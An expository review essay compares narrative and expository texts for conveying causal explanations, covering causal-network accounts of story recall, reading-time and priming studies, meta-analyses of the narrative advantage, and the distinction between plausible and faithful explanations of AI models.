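# Narrative versus expository text in comprehending causal explanations

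## What narrative, expository text and causal explanation mean

Narrative and expository texts are the two broadest kinds of prose. A narrative text reports events in time, usually events that characters with goals bring about, and connects them by cause and effect. An expository text informs its readers by describing, defining, classifying or arguing, as a textbook passage or an essay does. Psychologists have compared the two for decades, because readers tend to remember and understand stories better. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier experiments and found an average advantage of just over half a standard deviation. According to one leading account, this advantage comes from the dense causal links between the events of a story. If that account is right, anyone who has to explain a hidden mechanism has a reason to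 tell it as a story, including researchers who try to explain what an AI model computes.

### One process, two texts

Take the valves of the heart. Here is how they work, told as a story:

> Ana was late, so she ran for the bus. Blood filled the upper chambers of her heart, pushed open the valves below and dropped into the lower chambers. Then the lower chambers squeezed, the valves snapped shut, and the blood had nowhere to go but out to her lungs and legs.

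And here as exposition:

> Valves separate the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) from the lower chambers (the ventricles). They open in one direction only, so blood can pass from an atrium to the ventricle below it but cannot flow back.

The events in the story start because Ana wants something, while the second passage has no character with a goal. The story uses the past tense and follows the order in which things happened, while the exposition describes an arrangement that always holds, not a sequence of events. The connective "so" joins one event to the next in the story, but in the exposition it joins a property of valves to a consequence that holds at every beat. The exposition covers all healthy hearts, whereas the story covers one heart on one morning, and the reader has to work out how much of it applies to other people's hearts.

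The passages also differ in content. The story adds a bus and leaves out the exposition's terms "atria" and "ventricles". A reader who recalls more of the story may therefore just be remembering the bus.

Published narratives and expository texts also differ in both form and content. Mar and colleagues describe stories as mostly about people and their conflicts, told in everyday vocabulary, whereas essays and textbooks tend to introduce unfamiliar concepts. Clinton, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, report that expository texts use longer and rarer words, while narratives contain more connectives and more pronouns such as "he" and "she", which can help readers keep track of a character. However, the words within an expository text overlap more in meaning, which should make its ideas easier to connect. An experiment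 that compares a folk tale with a chemistry chapter therefore compares topics and vocabulary as well as form.

Many texts fall between narrative and exposition, such as narrative journalism, which Mar and colleagues mention. Norris, Guilbert and colleagues (2005), in *A Theoretical Framework for Narrative Explanation in Science*, treat narrativity as a matter of degree and name eight elements that contribute to it: particular events, past time, agency, a narrator, a reader who takes the text as a story, a purpose, a structure that runs from imbalance through complication to outcome, and "narrative appetite", the wish to know what happens next. They suspect that the first three matter most. Primo Levi's account of a carbon atom, which leaves a piece of limestone, enters a vine leaf and ends up in somebody's breath, has events, a narrator and some suspense. But Norris and colleagues find that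 the sense of story is considerably weaker because the atom has no desires. A chronological list of Leucippus, Newton, Dalton and Bohr is a chronicle of atomic theory. It becomes a narrative only when the earlier entries help to bring about the later ones.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of narrative. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* says that this inconsistency, together with differences in style and content between studies, makes it hard to separate the effects of narrative from those of other features, such as emotional language.

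### Narrative explanation

A narrative explanation tells the sequence of causally relevant events that led to the thing it explains. Norris and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which a mayor's paresis, a brain disease, is explained by his untreated syphilis. Few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so no doctor could have predicted the mayor's illness, but once he has it, the syphilis explains it. Reasoning back from an outcome to its causes is called retrodiction, and Norris and colleagues consider it typical of narrative explanation.

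Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws. He replied that a sequence explains its outcome only if lawlike connections hold between the stages, even if the teller leaves them unstated. Norris and colleagues admit that this intuition is hard to deny. The weak point of narrative is that a writer can put almost any series of events in order and join them with "then" without establishing that each one caused the next.

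Some questions suit narrative explanation better than others. Explaining why bighorn sheep evolved in the Rocky Mountains means recounting a particular series of events, whereas the explanation of why a cannonball flew 2,000 feet applies to every cannonball fired in the same way. Norris and colleagues checked two published science texts against their eight elements. A vivid account of the extinction of the dinosaurs qualified as a narrative explanation. A passage on the particle model of matter did not, although it was offered as an "explanatory story", because it describes kinds of event, such as salt dissolving, rather than any particular event. The explanation of how heart valves work is also general. Ana's run for the bus adds a particular event to it, but the valves work the same way without that event.

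### What readers build from a text

Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, distinguish two products of reading. The textbase represents the meaning the text expresses. The situation model represents the state of affairs the text describes, and building one generally requires knowledge the reader already has. Their example is an instructional text about the heart, with valves that open one way like trapdoors. A reader who has only the textbase can recite the sentences and say that they are about valves. To infer anything about how a heart behaves, the reader must also picture the atria above the ventricles, with the valves in the walls between them.

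A classic experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, described in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998), shows the difference. People listened to a sentence in which three turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. Listeners rarely made that mistake when the turtles rested *beside* the log. The false sentence changed only one pronoun in both cases, but a fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, so the false sentence described the scene those listeners already had in mind.

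Readers need more than links between neighbouring sentences to build a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky reproduce a text about two Danish fishmongers in which each sentence refers to something in the one before. The text moves through a cousin in prison, a wife, her lost bathing cap and her double-parked car, but the sentences together do not describe a coherent situation. A full model covers time, place, causes and motives as well as people and objects.

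No text states every link. Clinton and colleagues give the standard example: "Katie poured water on the bonfire. The fire went out." Readers conclude that the water put the fire out. This is a bridging inference, which supplies a link the text leaves out. Readers also make elaborative inferences, for instance that someone eating pancakes used a fork, but they can follow the text without them.

Bridging takes effort. *Text and picture integration during bridging information processing* (Zhang, Tsimpli and Schmidt, 2025) describes an early experiment by Haviland and Clark in which participants read that Eugene got very drunk "again" this Christmas. They read this sentence more slowly after reading that he went to a lot of parties last Christmas than after reading that he was drunk then. The paper also cites a later study of picture stories, in which people often misremembered events they had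 inferred as events they had seen. A reader who infers a missing cause may likewise come to believe that the text supplied it.

### What the studies measure

Experiments on text use several kinds of test, and a text can do well on one and badly on another. For the heart passages they might look like this:

| Outcome | A possible task |
|---|---|
| Recall | Write down everything you remember. |
| Comprehension | Which way do the valves open? Why can't the blood flow back? |
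| Transfer | What happens to the blood if a valve no longer closes fully? |
| Confidence | How well did you understand the passage? |
| Persuasion | How convincing did you find it? |

Readers score as much on a recall test for remembering the bus as for remembering the valves. Comprehension questions are harder to interpret because, as Kintsch and Rawson point out, some draw mainly on memory for the material, some on deeper understanding and some on both. The label "comprehension" therefore doesn't show which of these a study measured, so Clinton and colleagues looked only at tests of inference. In one such test, a reader learns that a student forgot to set her alarm and missed her class, then decides as fast as possible whether "overslept" is an English word. A quick yes suggests that the reader had already inferred that the student overslept. Transfer is the most demanding test of whether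 someone has understood a mechanism, because readers can't remember the answer from the text.

Measures of confidence and persuasion rely on readers' reports of their own state of mind. Readers can misjudge how well they have understood a text (psychologists call this judgement metacomprehension), and a story can convince them without teaching them anything. Norris and colleagues cite research suggesting that a good narrative makes the information in it more plausible and persuasive. *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling* suggests that this is because people who think in narratives give single cases a great deal of weight as evidence. The difference between being convinced and understanding matters for AI because much of the evidence on AI explanations comes from such self-reports. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language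 AI Explanations*, list the qualities that earlier user studies examined, including understandability, satisfaction, confidence and convincingness. A reader could rate an explanation highly on all of these and still be unable to predict what the model will do next.

### Why stories might have the advantage

Mar and colleagues collect the reasons psychologists have proposed for why stories may be easier to understand and remember than essays. Stories share the causal and temporal structure of everyday life, in which people experience events in order, pursue goals and run into obstacles. The structure of an essay varies with its purpose. A character's goals also help readers explain why one event followed another. Because the topics are familiar, readers can easily infer, for example, that a character feels hurt when friends throw a party without inviting her. Stories stir emotion, which helps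 memory. Children hear stories before they can talk but meet essays only from about the age of eight or nine, and for most of history people passed on knowledge orally.

Several of these explanations could be true together, as Mar and colleagues stress, but they have different consequences for someone explaining a mechanism. An expository writer can put causes in order and mark them with "because", so if causal structure accounts for most of the advantage, exposition can have much of the same benefit without a story about Ana. Familiarity does not transfer so easily, since making the valves Ana's does not make them more familiar to the reader. Emotion might help readers remember the bus without helping them remember the valves. Norris and colleagues also report the possibility that part of the advantage comes from schooling, because schools teach reading mainly through stories and seldom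 teach pupils how to interpret anything else.

### Explaining what an AI model computes

Readers will need a few terms to follow the later evidence about AI. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, turns its input into numbers and transforms them in many steps to produce an output. An activation is the value of one unit in the network for a particular input. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers treat as representing one concept, such as a country or a polite tone. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the model that researchers describe as carrying out one task. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others while the model produced one output. In an intervention, researchers change an internal state and observe the effect on the output. If they suppress the supposed feature for France and the model stops answering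 "Paris", they have some evidence that the feature contributed to that answer.

An attribution graph concerns a single event, while a claim about a circuit is usually more general. A story fits the single event more naturally, but readers may mistake it for a general claim about the circuit.

Story form can also add things that are not in the evidence. Cedro and Martens show one prediction, that a loan applicant is a good credit risk, in several forms. The plainest is five scores for how far each fact about the applicant pushed the prediction one way or the other. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back, and her being a renter softens the concern further. The narrative adds this order of steps, which is not in the scores.

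*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A program trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but these are not guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. In this situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

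Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model worked would need no explanation. They also reject success at a task as a measure, using the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would know nothing about how the model decides. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

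Measuring faithfulness is hard. One common test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that every explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

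A reader can therefore remember an account of a model, understand the mechanism it describes and find it convincing, even though the model works differently. Does explaining a model's computation as a story help readers understand it, or hide gaps in the evidence?

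## How causal links predict what readers remember

If causal links make stories memorable, readers should remember events with many links better than events with few. Comparing events within one story keeps the topic, style and characters the same, which comparing a folk tale with a chemistry chapter does not. But researchers first need a rule for deciding which events cause which.

### From a chain to a network

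Roger Schank in 1975, and John Black and Gordon Bower in 1980, proposed that readers understand a story by finding its causal chain, a single line of events that runs from the opening to the outcome. Under this account, events off the chain are dead ends, and readers tend to forget them. Cevasco and Buralli (2023), in *Construction of coherence in the comprehension of narratives*, point out two weaknesses of this account. It allows each statement only one causal connection, and it gives no explicit criteria for telling when a connection exists.

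Tom Trabasso and several colleagues, including Paul van den Broek, dealt with both problems in papers from 1984 and 1985. They replaced the chain with a causal network, in which an event can have several causes and several effects, including ones much earlier or later in the story. Their counterfactual test counts event A as a cause of event B if, in the circumstances of the story, B would not have happened without A. A must also come before B and still be in force when B occurs, so a wish that a character has given up can't explain what she does next.

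The test also covers links other than physical causes. A goal can motivate an attempt to reach it, an event can cause a feeling, and one event can make another possible.

### Drawing the network of a story

An analyst begins by splitting the story into events:

1. The clock in Nadia's hall stopped.
2. Nadia wanted to get it going again.
3. She borrowed a screwdriver from a neighbour.
4. It began to rain.
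5. She looked up how to open the case.
6. She opened the case and pulled a dead moth out of the wheels.
7. The clock began to tick.

The next step is to ask the counterfactual question about each pair of events. If the clock had not stopped, Nadia would not have wanted to get it going, so event 1 caused event 2. Without that wish she would not have borrowed the screwdriver or looked up the instructions, and without the screwdriver or the instructions she could not have opened the case. If she had left the moth where it was, the clock would have stayed silent. The rain caused none of the other events, because they would all have happened on a dry day too.

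Some pairs pass the test only indirectly. If the clock had kept going, Nadia would not have borrowed a screwdriver, but only because she would not have wanted to mend anything. The analyst therefore draws no direct link from event 1 to event 3. The direct links are these:

| Event | Causes | Effects | Number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clock stops | none | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Nadia wants to mend it | 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 4 |
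| 3. Borrows screwdriver | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Rain | none | none | 0 |
| 5. Looks up instructions | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6. Removes moth | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 7. Clock ticks | 6 | none | 1 |

Finally, the analyst looks for paths from the opening to the outcome. One runs through the screwdriver (1, 2, 3, 6, 7) and another through the instructions (1, 2, 5, 6, 7). The rain is the only event on neither path. If only being on a path matters, readers should forget the rain and remember the other six events about equally well. If the number of links also matters, they should remember Nadia's wish and the removal of the moth best.

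The link from event 2 to event 6 is a judgement call. Frank, Koppen and colleagues, in *Predicting Without Modeling*, describe a stricter version of the test that leaves out a link whenever another event lies between the cause and the effect, as borrowing the screwdriver does here. Under that version, Nadia's wish would have three links instead of four. But Nadia could have had the screwdriver and the instructions and still left the clock alone if she had stopped caring about it, so the wish seems to have an effect of its own. Bloom, Fletcher and colleagues (1990), in *An on-line assessment of causal reasoning during comprehension*, also connect goals directly to distant outcomes. In one of their stories, a boy needs $50 to buy a bike, and they link this goal in the second sentence to the purchase in the last.

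The test also applies only inside the story. If Nadia had whispered a spell at event 6 and the clock had begun to tick, an analyst would draw the same link, because the spell worked in that story. The number of links can therefore help predict what readers will remember, but it doesn't show whether the causes are real.

### Which events readers recall

In *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, Fletcher and Bloom (1988) asked 48 psychology students to read eight ten-sentence stories and then write down four of them from memory. In one story, a farmer tries to scare a donkey into a barn by getting his dog to bark, and ends up dropping a stone on the cat's tail to make her scratch the dog. Fletcher and Bloom divided the stories into propositions, the smallest units of meaning, and counted how many students recalled each one.

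Membership in an event on the causal chain explained 24% of the variance in how often students recalled each proposition, and the number of causal links explained 22%. Together the two measures explained only 27%. They overlap heavily because an event on the chain has links by definition. Chain membership uniquely explained 5% of the variance, and the number of links uniquely explained 2%. The number of other propositions that mentioned the same person or thing explained 2% on its own and nothing beyond the causal measures.

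These figures are respectable for such a simple count, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Bloom and colleagues report recall rates for each clause of Danny's story, which 25 students read. All of them recalled that he bought the bike, and 24 recalled that he wanted it. Only one recalled the clause "He knew he would have to find a job", even though it connects Danny's determination to get the money with his call to the newspaper about a paper route. His parents had already suggested a job two sentences earlier, so readers may have left the clause out because it added nothing new.

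Causal links also predict what readers consider important. Cevasco and Buralli report that readers include events on the causal chain in their summaries more often than dead ends and rate them as more important. Trabasso and Sperry found in 1985 that students rated events with more links as more important. In 1986, van den Broek and Trabasso rewrote stories so that the same goal was the main goal in one version and a step towards a larger goal in another. Readers omitted the demoted goal from their summaries more often only when it had also lost causal links. Because the experimenters changed the links, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

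None of these tasks tests transfer, and Fletcher and Bloom even told their students to use the exact words of the story if possible.

### How many links a reader can find

An analyst can compare every event with every other, but a reader can connect each new sentence only with the few earlier ideas still in mind. Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk built this limit into an influential model of reading, in which readers process a text in cycles of about one sentence and carry a few propositions over from each cycle to the next. They can connect two propositions only if both are in short-term memory at once. If *p* is the chance of recalling a proposition processed in one cycle, the chance for one processed in *k* cycles is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.4, three cycles raise the chance of recall from 40% to about 78%.

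Kintsch and van Dijk suggested that readers carry over the main topic and the most recent propositions connected with it from one sentence to the next. Fletcher and Bloom calculated that readers who did this would find only 43% of the causal links in the eight stories, unless they kept searching their memory for the rest. Fletcher and Bloom proposed that readers instead carry over the latest event that has a cause but no effect yet, because the next sentence is likely to describe its effect. Readers would then find 61% of the links. They would find 70% if they also carried over the character's current goal, but this takes up more short-term memory.

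Fletcher and Bloom then used each strategy to predict the students' recall, based on how long each proposition would stay in short-term memory and the connections it could form there. The second strategy predicted recall best, accounting for 31% of the variance. Adding the goal lowered the figure to 27%, and Kintsch and van Dijk's strategy accounted for 21%. When a computer picked the same number of propositions at random, the figure was 18%, all of it due to causal links within single sentences.

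In the clock story, a reader who follows the best strategy has the borrowed screwdriver in mind when the rain starts, and keeps it in mind because the rain has no cause in the story. Event 5, in which Nadia looks up instructions, is then slightly surprising because the screwdriver doesn't explain it, and the reader has to think back to her wish to mend the clock.

Bloom and colleagues looked for signs of this process in reading times. Their 25 students read the eight stories one word at a time, pressing a button for each word, and averaged 247 milliseconds per word. Each causal link between a clause and the events the reader should have had in mind added 58 milliseconds per word. Possible links to events that should have dropped out of mind did not increase reading time. When a sentence had no causal connection to anything in mind, readers slowed down at its end, and they slowed down more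 when the missing cause was further back in the network. They also seemed to search back when a sentence fulfilled an earlier goal.

Readers thus appear to find fewer causal links than an analyst does. In Danny's story, they can find only 22 of the 33 links without searching long-term memory.

### Links between distant events

In *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, van den Broek and Lorch (1993) used three priming experiments to test whether readers store a story as a linear chain, with each event connected only to its neighbours in the text. Priming means that thinking of one thing makes it easier to recognise another. Participants read short stories and then decided as fast as possible whether an event had occurred in one of them. Just before each decision, they read a sentence that reminded them of either the story in general or one particular event.

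Participants recognised an event faster after a reminder of one of its causes or effects than after a reminder of an unrelated event or of the story as a whole. This held even when other events separated the two in the text, which a network can explain but a linear chain can't. In the clock story, a reminder that Nadia wanted to mend the clock should help readers recognise that she looked up instructions, even though the screwdriver and the rain come in between.

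Readers may recover the distant links they need, especially links to a goal, and overlook others. That would make this result consistent with the reading times, which suggested that readers miss many distant links.

O'Brien and Myers (1987), in *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text*, found a similar effect when people had to answer questions. Their 40 students read 16 passages, such as one about a woman's Christmas shopping, and answered one question about an early detail (the doll she chose for her daughter) and one about a late detail (the pie she bought on the way home). Position in the text made no difference to answer times, which averaged 1.94 seconds for the early question and 1.95 seconds for the late one. Differences between passages depended on how many causal links a detail had and how many steps separated it from the opening or the end. The exact size of these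 effects is uncertain because O'Brien and Myers tried eleven predictors on only 16 passages.

Shared concepts, rather than causality, might explain priming. Events that cause one another usually involve the same people and things, so a word like "clock" could bring another event to mind even if causality played no role. The psychologist Dopkins notes that the results of an earlier priming study fitted networks based entirely on shared concepts. To separate the two explanations, researchers need sentences in which causality and topic vary independently.

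### How closely related the events should be

Keenan, Baillet and Brown (1984) and Myers, Shinjo and Duffy (1987) used pairs of sentences instead of whole stories. They kept the second sentence the same and varied how directly the first explained it. Suppose the second sentence is "In the morning the vase lay in pieces." A close cause would be "Ben knocked the vase off the shelf." A moderately related sentence would be "Ben left the cat in the room overnight", and a distant one would be "Ben bought a vase at the market."

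People read the second sentence faster the more closely the first explained it, but they recalled moderately related pairs best. This is probably because readers of the moderate pair have to infer that the cat knocked over the vase. The inference links the two sentences in memory, which gives readers another way to recall one from the other later. The close pair needs no inference, and the distant pair gives readers too little to infer from.

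Other experiments support the idea that working out a connection helps memory. A 1995 study by Fletcher and colleagues compared sentences whose two clauses shared only a person or thing with sentences whose clauses were also causally connected. People who just read the sentences remembered both kinds equally well. The causal connection helped only those who had to explain how the clauses were related. *Effects of elaboration and relational distinctiveness on sentence memory* (1988) reports that adding information to a sentence reliably improved memory for the sentence only when the addition was causally connected to it.

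Wolfe, Magliano and Larsen (2005), in *Causal and Semantic Relatedness in Discourse Understanding and Representation*, varied causality and topic separately. In one set of sentence pairs, the second sentence always described Malcolm arriving at a hospital unconscious. In two versions, he had either collapsed while treating patients or been hit on the head by a stray baseball. Both events explain the hospital visit, but only the first is about medicine. In the other two versions, he was a family doctor or had a great seat at a baseball game, and neither explains why he was unconscious.

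Fifty-two students read 32 such pairs and later tried to recall the second sentence when they saw the first. They recalled 81% of the sentences with both a close causal connection and a related topic, 80% of those with only one of the two, and 59% of those with neither. Having both connections therefore helped recall almost no more than having one. Causality mattered more for reading times, since students read the second sentence faster after a close cause whether or not the topics were related.

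These results show no peak for moderately related pairs, but an experiment with only two degrees of causal relatedness could not have revealed one. Wolfe and colleagues also cite the 1987 experiment for a simpler finding, that memory is better after a close cause. A writer who wants readers to remember an explanation should therefore be careful about leaving gaps on purpose. Readers may also fill a gap wrongly. The clock story never states that the moth stopped the clock, yet most readers will probably remember it that way.

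### Longer stories and automatic analysis

Most of this evidence comes from short stories that researchers wrote for the studies, and much of it is correlational. Events with many causal links are often also a story's goals and turning points, which readers might remember for other reasons. Experiments that directly changed the links help address this problem, but they used even simpler texts.

Lee and Chen (2022), in *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, had fifteen people watch ten short films in a brain scanner and then retell them aloud. Several coders marked which events were causally related, and Lee and Chen measured each link's strength by the share of coders who marked it. They also used a language program to measure how similar the event descriptions were in meaning.

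People were more likely to recall an event the more strongly it was connected to others. The correlation with recall was .29 for causal connections and .20 for similarity of meaning, and each predicted recall after Lee and Chen controlled for the other. A preregistered experiment with 393 people and ten new films gave the same result. Causal connections accounted for about 8% of the variance in recall, much less than the 22% in Fletcher and Bloom's stories. The first figure concerns whole film events and the second single propositions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that causal links predict memory less well outside tidy laboratory stories.

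In *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* (2026), Li, Ni and colleagues let some readers choose what happened next in stories, while others followed the same plots without choosing. Causal connections predicted recall in every group, and the effect did not differ significantly between groups. Similarity of meaning predicted recall less well for readers who had made their own choices, perhaps because they connected the events with their own experiences.

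Similarity of meaning is also an important influence on recall. *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time* reports that it predicted recall immediately, a day later and a week later, in both young and older adults. Having many causal links is therefore only one reason why an event may be remembered. These links seem to help with expository text as well as stories, since Cevasco and Buralli report that adding causal connections to textbook passages helps students recall them.

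All these studies rely on people to decide what causes what, and their decisions are at least consistent. In *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* (van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues, 2000), 30 students continued a story at 16 points, and two judges agreed in 91% of cases on whether a continuation was causally related to the sentence before it. The judges found that 86% of the continuations were, so writers as well as readers seem to expect causal links.

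But a simple count of the links that pass the counterfactual test gives each one the same weight, even though some are stronger than others. An event can be necessary for another without making it likely. Nadia needed the screwdriver to open the case, but people borrow screwdrivers for many reasons, whereas removing the moth made it likely that the clock would tick. Van den Broek and colleagues consider a causal relation strongest when the first event is both necessary for the second and enough to bring it about.

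Researchers tried to automate part of the analysis well before today's language models. In 2003 Trabasso and Bartolone used a program that started from hand-drawn causal links and adjusted their strengths as it processed a story. They wanted to predict how people would complete the words "If only..." after reading about a man who died in a car accident. The adjusted strengths accounted for 82% of the variance in the answers. Frank and colleagues showed that the original strengths, which came from human judgements about causes, accounted for 81%, so the program's adjustments added only one percentage point.

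Language models can now propose causal links. Li and colleagues describe a method that uses GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, although they used human raters for their main analysis. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that earlier models did well when a story told causes before effects and worse when it did not. They also fell back on general world knowledge and made more mistakes as stories grew longer. Asking a model to write out the causal graph first made its answers more reliable.

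Even a model that finds plausible causes may not choose the ones readers would. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) tested how verb forms affect judgments of cause. People more often treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one when the story presents it as still going on ("was opening the case") than as complete ("opened the case"). Larger models came closer to human answers for events still going on, but for completed events, all the models named the earlier event as the cause less often than people did.

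## What meta-analyses found about stories and expository texts

The number of causal links helps predict which parts of a story readers will remember, but it can't show whether they remember stories better than expository texts. Some experiments that directly compare the two favour stories, some favour exposition and some find no difference. Researchers use meta-analyses to average the results of many experiments and look for reasons why they differ. Mar and colleagues did one on memory and comprehension, and Clinton and colleagues did one on inferences.

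### The size of the advantage

Mar and colleagues examined 689 articles and kept 37, each reporting an experiment that tested people on both stories and expository texts with the same measure. They left out studies in which everyone read the two texts in the same order, since tiredness or practice could then be mistaken for an effect of the text. The 37 articles included 150 comparisons and 33,078 participants.

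They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. In one sample from a reading test that Pomplun and Omar analysed in 2001, students averaged 84% on narrative passages and 75% on expository ones, with standard deviations of 10 and 11 percentage points. The 9-point difference is about 0.86 standard deviations.

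The average effect size across all the comparisons was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.79. If the scores of story readers and expository readers follow bell curves of the same width, the average story reader would score higher than about 71% of the expository readers, or 62% to 79% across the confidence interval. But if you picked one reader from each group at random, the expository reader would still do better about 35% of the time.

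Mar and colleagues also calculated averages for parts of the data:

| Comparisons | Articles | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Memory | 14 | 57 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Comprehension | 29 | 93 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Aged 16 or under | 18 | 73 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1.01 |
| Adults | 19 | 77 | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.77 |
| Immediate test | 32 | 136 | 0.56 | 0.30 to 0.81 |
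| Delayed test | 4 | 14 | 0.53 | −0.31 to 1.36 |
| Content not controlled | 29 | 108 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Content controlled | 8 | 42 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 |

Stories had a larger advantage for memory than for comprehension, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .09), nor was it significant in the six articles that measured both. The division between memory and comprehension is also rough, because twelve of the 57 memory results come from a study of cloze tests. In these tests people fill in words missing from a passage, which arguably measures comprehension as much as memory. Mar and colleagues did not analyse transfer separately, so neither average shows whether readers could apply a mechanism to a new case.

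### How much the results vary

The results of individual experiments range much more widely than the confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average. In about a quarter of the 150 comparisons, people did better with the expository text, sometimes by about one standard deviation. At the other extreme, three comparisons from one study of reading in Greek favored stories by more than three standard deviations.

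Mar and colleagues report an *I*² of 98%, meaning that they attribute 98% of the variability to real differences between the effects and 2% to sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of people. Meta-Analysis Workshops' *Common Mistakes in Meta-Analysis and How to Avoid Them* points out that *I*² is not an absolute measure of how much effects vary. Because it is a proportion, it can be high even when the effects differ little, if the samples are large enough to make sampling error tiny. In this meta-analysis, however, the individual results do differ widely.

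Mar and colleagues tested seven possible reasons why results varied between studies, including the readers' age, the difficulty of the texts and whether people read or listened. None had a significant effect, and much of the variation remained after they accounted for each one. Some categories had so few studies that they may have missed real causes. So a teacher who turns a chapter into a story can't count on a gain of half a standard deviation, or on any gain.

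### One reading test, three quarters of the participants

Two samples from Pomplun and Omar's article, with 12,562 and 12,102 students, make up about 75% of the participants in the meta-analysis. If every participant counted equally, the overall result would mostly reflect one reading test.

Mar and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. In a simple model of this kind, the weight of a result is 1 ÷ (*v* + *τ*²), where *v* is its sampling variance and *τ*² is the variance of the true effects. A larger sample reduces *v* but not *τ*². For example, a study with 100 people in two equal groups has a *v* of about 0.04, and one with 12,000 has a *v* of about 0.0003. If *τ*² is 0.5, the larger study gets only 8% more weight. In a model that assumed one true effect for all studies, it would get 120 times the weight.

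The reading test therefore doesn't dominate the average. When Mar and colleagues removed one study at a time and recalculated, the result always stayed between 0.48 and 0.59. However, the total of 33,078 participants makes the evidence seem more precise than it is. The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much results vary across the 37 articles, so another 10,000 students taking the same test would barely narrow it. Because they would read the same passages, we would learn more about those passages but little about stories in general.

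### Missing studies, missing delays and matched content

Random-effects models give small studies more influence relative to large ones than fixed-effect models do (Borenstein, 2010). This is a drawback if small studies are more likely to be published when they find a big difference, which is one form of publication bias.

Mar and colleagues looked for this bias with Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects. Less precise studies did, with *g* about 0.27 higher for each 0.1 increase in standard error. When they tested each outcome separately, they found signs of bias for memory (*p* = .02) but not for comprehension (*p* = .30). The estimate of 0.72 for memory is therefore more likely to be too high than the 0.48 for comprehension, and Mar and colleagues say the memory advantage needs further investigation.

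The test can't confirm or rule out publication bias. Mar and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between studies can produce the same pattern as bias, and these studies differ a great deal. The result for comprehension doesn't rule out bias, because its confidence interval includes a relationship as strong as the one for memory.

Only four articles in the meta-analysis tested people after a delay. Their average effect is close to the average for immediate tests, but it is compatible with anything from a modest advantage for expository texts to a very large one for stories. The meta-analysis therefore offers very little evidence about which kind of text helps readers remember an explanation a month later.

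The most important comparison for the causal account uses controlled content, where researchers tried to convey the same information in both forms. The averages with and without this control are almost identical, and Mar and colleagues suggest that earlier studies without it may therefore deserve less criticism. But the interval for controlled content runs from −0.13 to 1.27, which doesn't rule out that the advantage disappears when the content is the same. Studies also counted as controlled if the researchers reported trying to match the content, whether or not they succeeded. These studies supplied only 28% of the effect sizes, and Mar and colleagues call for more of them.

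### Inferences

Clinton and colleagues analysed 38 effect sizes from 19 studies with 1,714 participants and found that people made more correct inferences with narrative texts than with expository texts. The average *g* was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.66). If scores follow a bell curve, the average story reader would score higher than about 64% of the expository readers. Egger's test showed no sign of publication bias, but *I*² was again very high, at 97%.

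The scores included only valid inferences, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean readers tried to make fewer. In *Cognitive perspectives on the role of genre in reading comprehension*, McCarthy, van de Ven and colleagues describe second graders who often drew on their own knowledge to interpret expository texts but got the inferences wrong.

Clinton and colleagues also list the texts each study used, and many studies used only one or two of each kind. In one study, third graders read "Johnny and the Squirrel" and a passage about dinosaurs. In another, nine sixth graders read "The travellers and the bear" and a text about green buildings, and the four effect sizes ranged from −2.65 to 12.11. A difference in comprehension between the squirrel story and the dinosaur passage could come from the form, the subject or these particular pieces of writing. It could also come from the questions,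 which usually differed between the texts.

Three of the four studies that used identical sentences or whole texts in both conditions found better inferences with exposition, the opposite of the overall result. Clinton and colleagues point out that their comparison of texts with and without matched readability doesn't explain this.

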